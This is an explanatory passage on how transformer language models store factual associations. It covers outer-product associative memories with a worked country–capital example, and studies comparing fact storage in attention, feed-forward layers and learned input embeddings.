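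### A memory as a sum of outer products

Theory offers another reason to expect attention weights to hold facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied how many associations a matrix can store. Give each subject x an input vector e and each answer an output vector u. The matrix that stores all the pairs is the sum

W = Σ u_answer(x) e_xᵀ

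Each term is an outer product, a column times a row. Looking up a subject means multiplying W by the subject's vector, then choosing the answer whose vector has the highest dot product with the result.

For example, take three countries with the vectors Ireland (1, 0), France (0, 1) and Kenya (−0.6, −0.8), and three capitals with the vectors Dublin (0, 1), Paris (1, 0) and Nairobi (−0.8, −0.6). The outer products, written row by row, are:

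- Ireland and Dublin: (0, 0), (1, 0)
- France and Paris: (0, 1), (0, 0)
- Kenya and Nairobi: (0.48, 0.64), (0.36, 0.48)

They add up to a matrix W with the rows (0.48, 1.64) and (1.36, 0.48), which gives these scores:

| Country | Dublin | Paris | Nairobi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | **1.36** | 0.48 | −1.20 |
| France | 0.48 | **1.64** | −1.60 |
| Kenya | −1.20 | −1.60 | **2.00** |

All three answers are right, although the vectors have only two dimensions. The matrix couldn't return three arbitrary output vectors exactly, but it only has to score the right answer highest.

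Setting the 1.36 in the bottom left of W to zero changes Ireland's top answer to Paris, while France and Kenya keep theirs. But 0.36 of that weight came from Kenya, and Nairobi's score falls from 2.00 to 1.51. This drop doesn't show up in the test because Nairobi had a large lead, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the weight stores only Ireland's capital. In a real model, each weight could contain small contributions from a great many facts.

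Nichani and colleagues proved that a d × d matrix can store about as many associations between random d-dimensional vectors as it has weights, d², up to logarithmic factors. Roughly, the right answer gets a score of about 1 from its own outer product. Each of the other N − 1 terms typically adds or subtracts about 1/d, because it is the product of two overlaps of about 1/√d each. These random terms largely cancel, leaving noise of about √N/d, which stays small as long as N is well below d².

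They also proved that a feed-forward layer with m neurons can store close to m × d associations. The first calculation isn't specific to feed-forward layers, though, so the matrices in attention heads can store associations in the same way.

### Trading feed-forward weights for attention

To compare the two, Nichani and colleagues devised a simple recall task. A subject and a relation appear somewhere in a sequence of irrelevant tokens, and a one-layer transformer has to produce the answer. With S subjects and R relations there are S × R facts. They proved that the model can answer every prompt correctly in either of two ways, again up to logarithmic factors:

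- The feed-forward layer stores the facts. Attention picks out the subject and the relation and adds their vectors, and the feed-forward layer maps each sum to an answer. This needs m × d to be at least about S × R.
- Attention stores the facts, and the model has no feed-forward layer. If there are H heads of size h and each relation has at most D possible answers, this needs H × h to be at least about S + R, and d to be at least about the larger of R and D.

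In the second design, the subject promotes everything associated with it and the relation promotes all of its possible answers, so the right answer, which both promote, gets the highest total. Chughtai and colleagues found a very similar adding-up of partial answers in Pythia.

Trained models could also use one kind of weight in place of the other. On a set of 1,024 possible facts, Nichani and colleagues reduced the number of feed-forward weights and increased the number of attention weights, and accuracy stayed near 100%. Feed-forward weights could replace only some of the attention weights, because the model always needs attention to find the subject and the relation among the other tokens.

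They also found that a simplified version of the model learns in stages. It first learns which answers fit the relation and ignores the subject, so it would answer a question about France's capital with a random capital. It learns the individual facts later. A localisation method applied at the first stage could find weights that promote capitals even though the model has not yet learned any country's capital.

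One-layer models with random, fixed token vectors differ greatly from real language models, but deeper models provide similar evidence. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information about invented people a model can store. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those without any feed-forward layers stored nearly as much per parameter. Removing the feed-forward layers still reduces total capacity, because it removes parameters. Feed-forward layers may therefore hold most of a model's facts simply because they contain most of its weights, without being specially suited to storage.

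### Facts in the input vectors

Nichani and colleagues kept the token vectors fixed, but real models learn them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* compares trainable and fixed vectors in a one-layer model trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. With trainable vectors, the model needed only 128 dimensions to learn all the facts, but with fixed random vectors it needed 512 for 16 relations.

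When the input vectors were trained, they contained the facts. For each relation, a linear map could recover the right answer from the subject's input vector almost perfectly. When the vectors were fixed, the map did no better than chance, so the facts had to be in the other weights. Models with the same design, trained on the same kind of facts, can therefore store them in different places, depending on which weights training can change.

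Although the number of dimensions is low, the 65,536 facts take up roughly 790,000 bits, at about 12 bits each. The table of input vectors has ample room for them, with 4,096 × 128 entries, or about 524,000 numbers.

To test what the feed-forward layer was doing, the researchers then froze the trained model, invented a new set of facts, and rewrote only the subjects' input vectors to encode the new answers. The layer retrieved many of the new facts with no further training. It had learned to select the attribute that matches the relation, whatever the facts are. Rewriting the vectors is a much better way to test whether the layer stores facts than removing it, but it requires knowing how the model encodes facts in its input vectors.

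It is unclear how far this applies to large models, where a name often spans several tokens and so has no input vector of its own. In five pretrained models, the researchers could use linear maps to read many facts from the vector at the subject's last token. The results were usually best 50% to 80% of the way through the network and clearly weaker at the input. Those findings are correlational, and earlier feed-forward layers could have added the facts.

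### Learning to reach a fixed store

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, a model built so that all the facts are in the feed-forward layer. Each prompt gives two subjects with their answers and then a third subject, as in "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model has to work out the relation, here nationality, and then look up the third answer.

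Huang and colleagues froze the feed-forward layer and trained only the attention weights. At first, attention treats all the tokens alike, so on difficult prompts the model can't distinguish the right relation from others that link the same names in a different way. After training, attention gives one subject and its answer equal weight, and weights the other pair differently. In the experiments, eight training prompts were often enough for high accuracy. They also proved that the number of prompts needed grows very slowly with the number of stored facts.

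Here the facts are built into the feed-forward layer, so their location is known, and that layer does not change during training. Comparing the model's answers before and after training would show that changing the attention weights enabled the model to recall facts, even though those weights contain none of them. This setup is much simpler than a real model because it has one layer and the training data include the correct relation as an intermediate step. But the attention pattern also appeared when the feed-forward layer had learned the facts through training.
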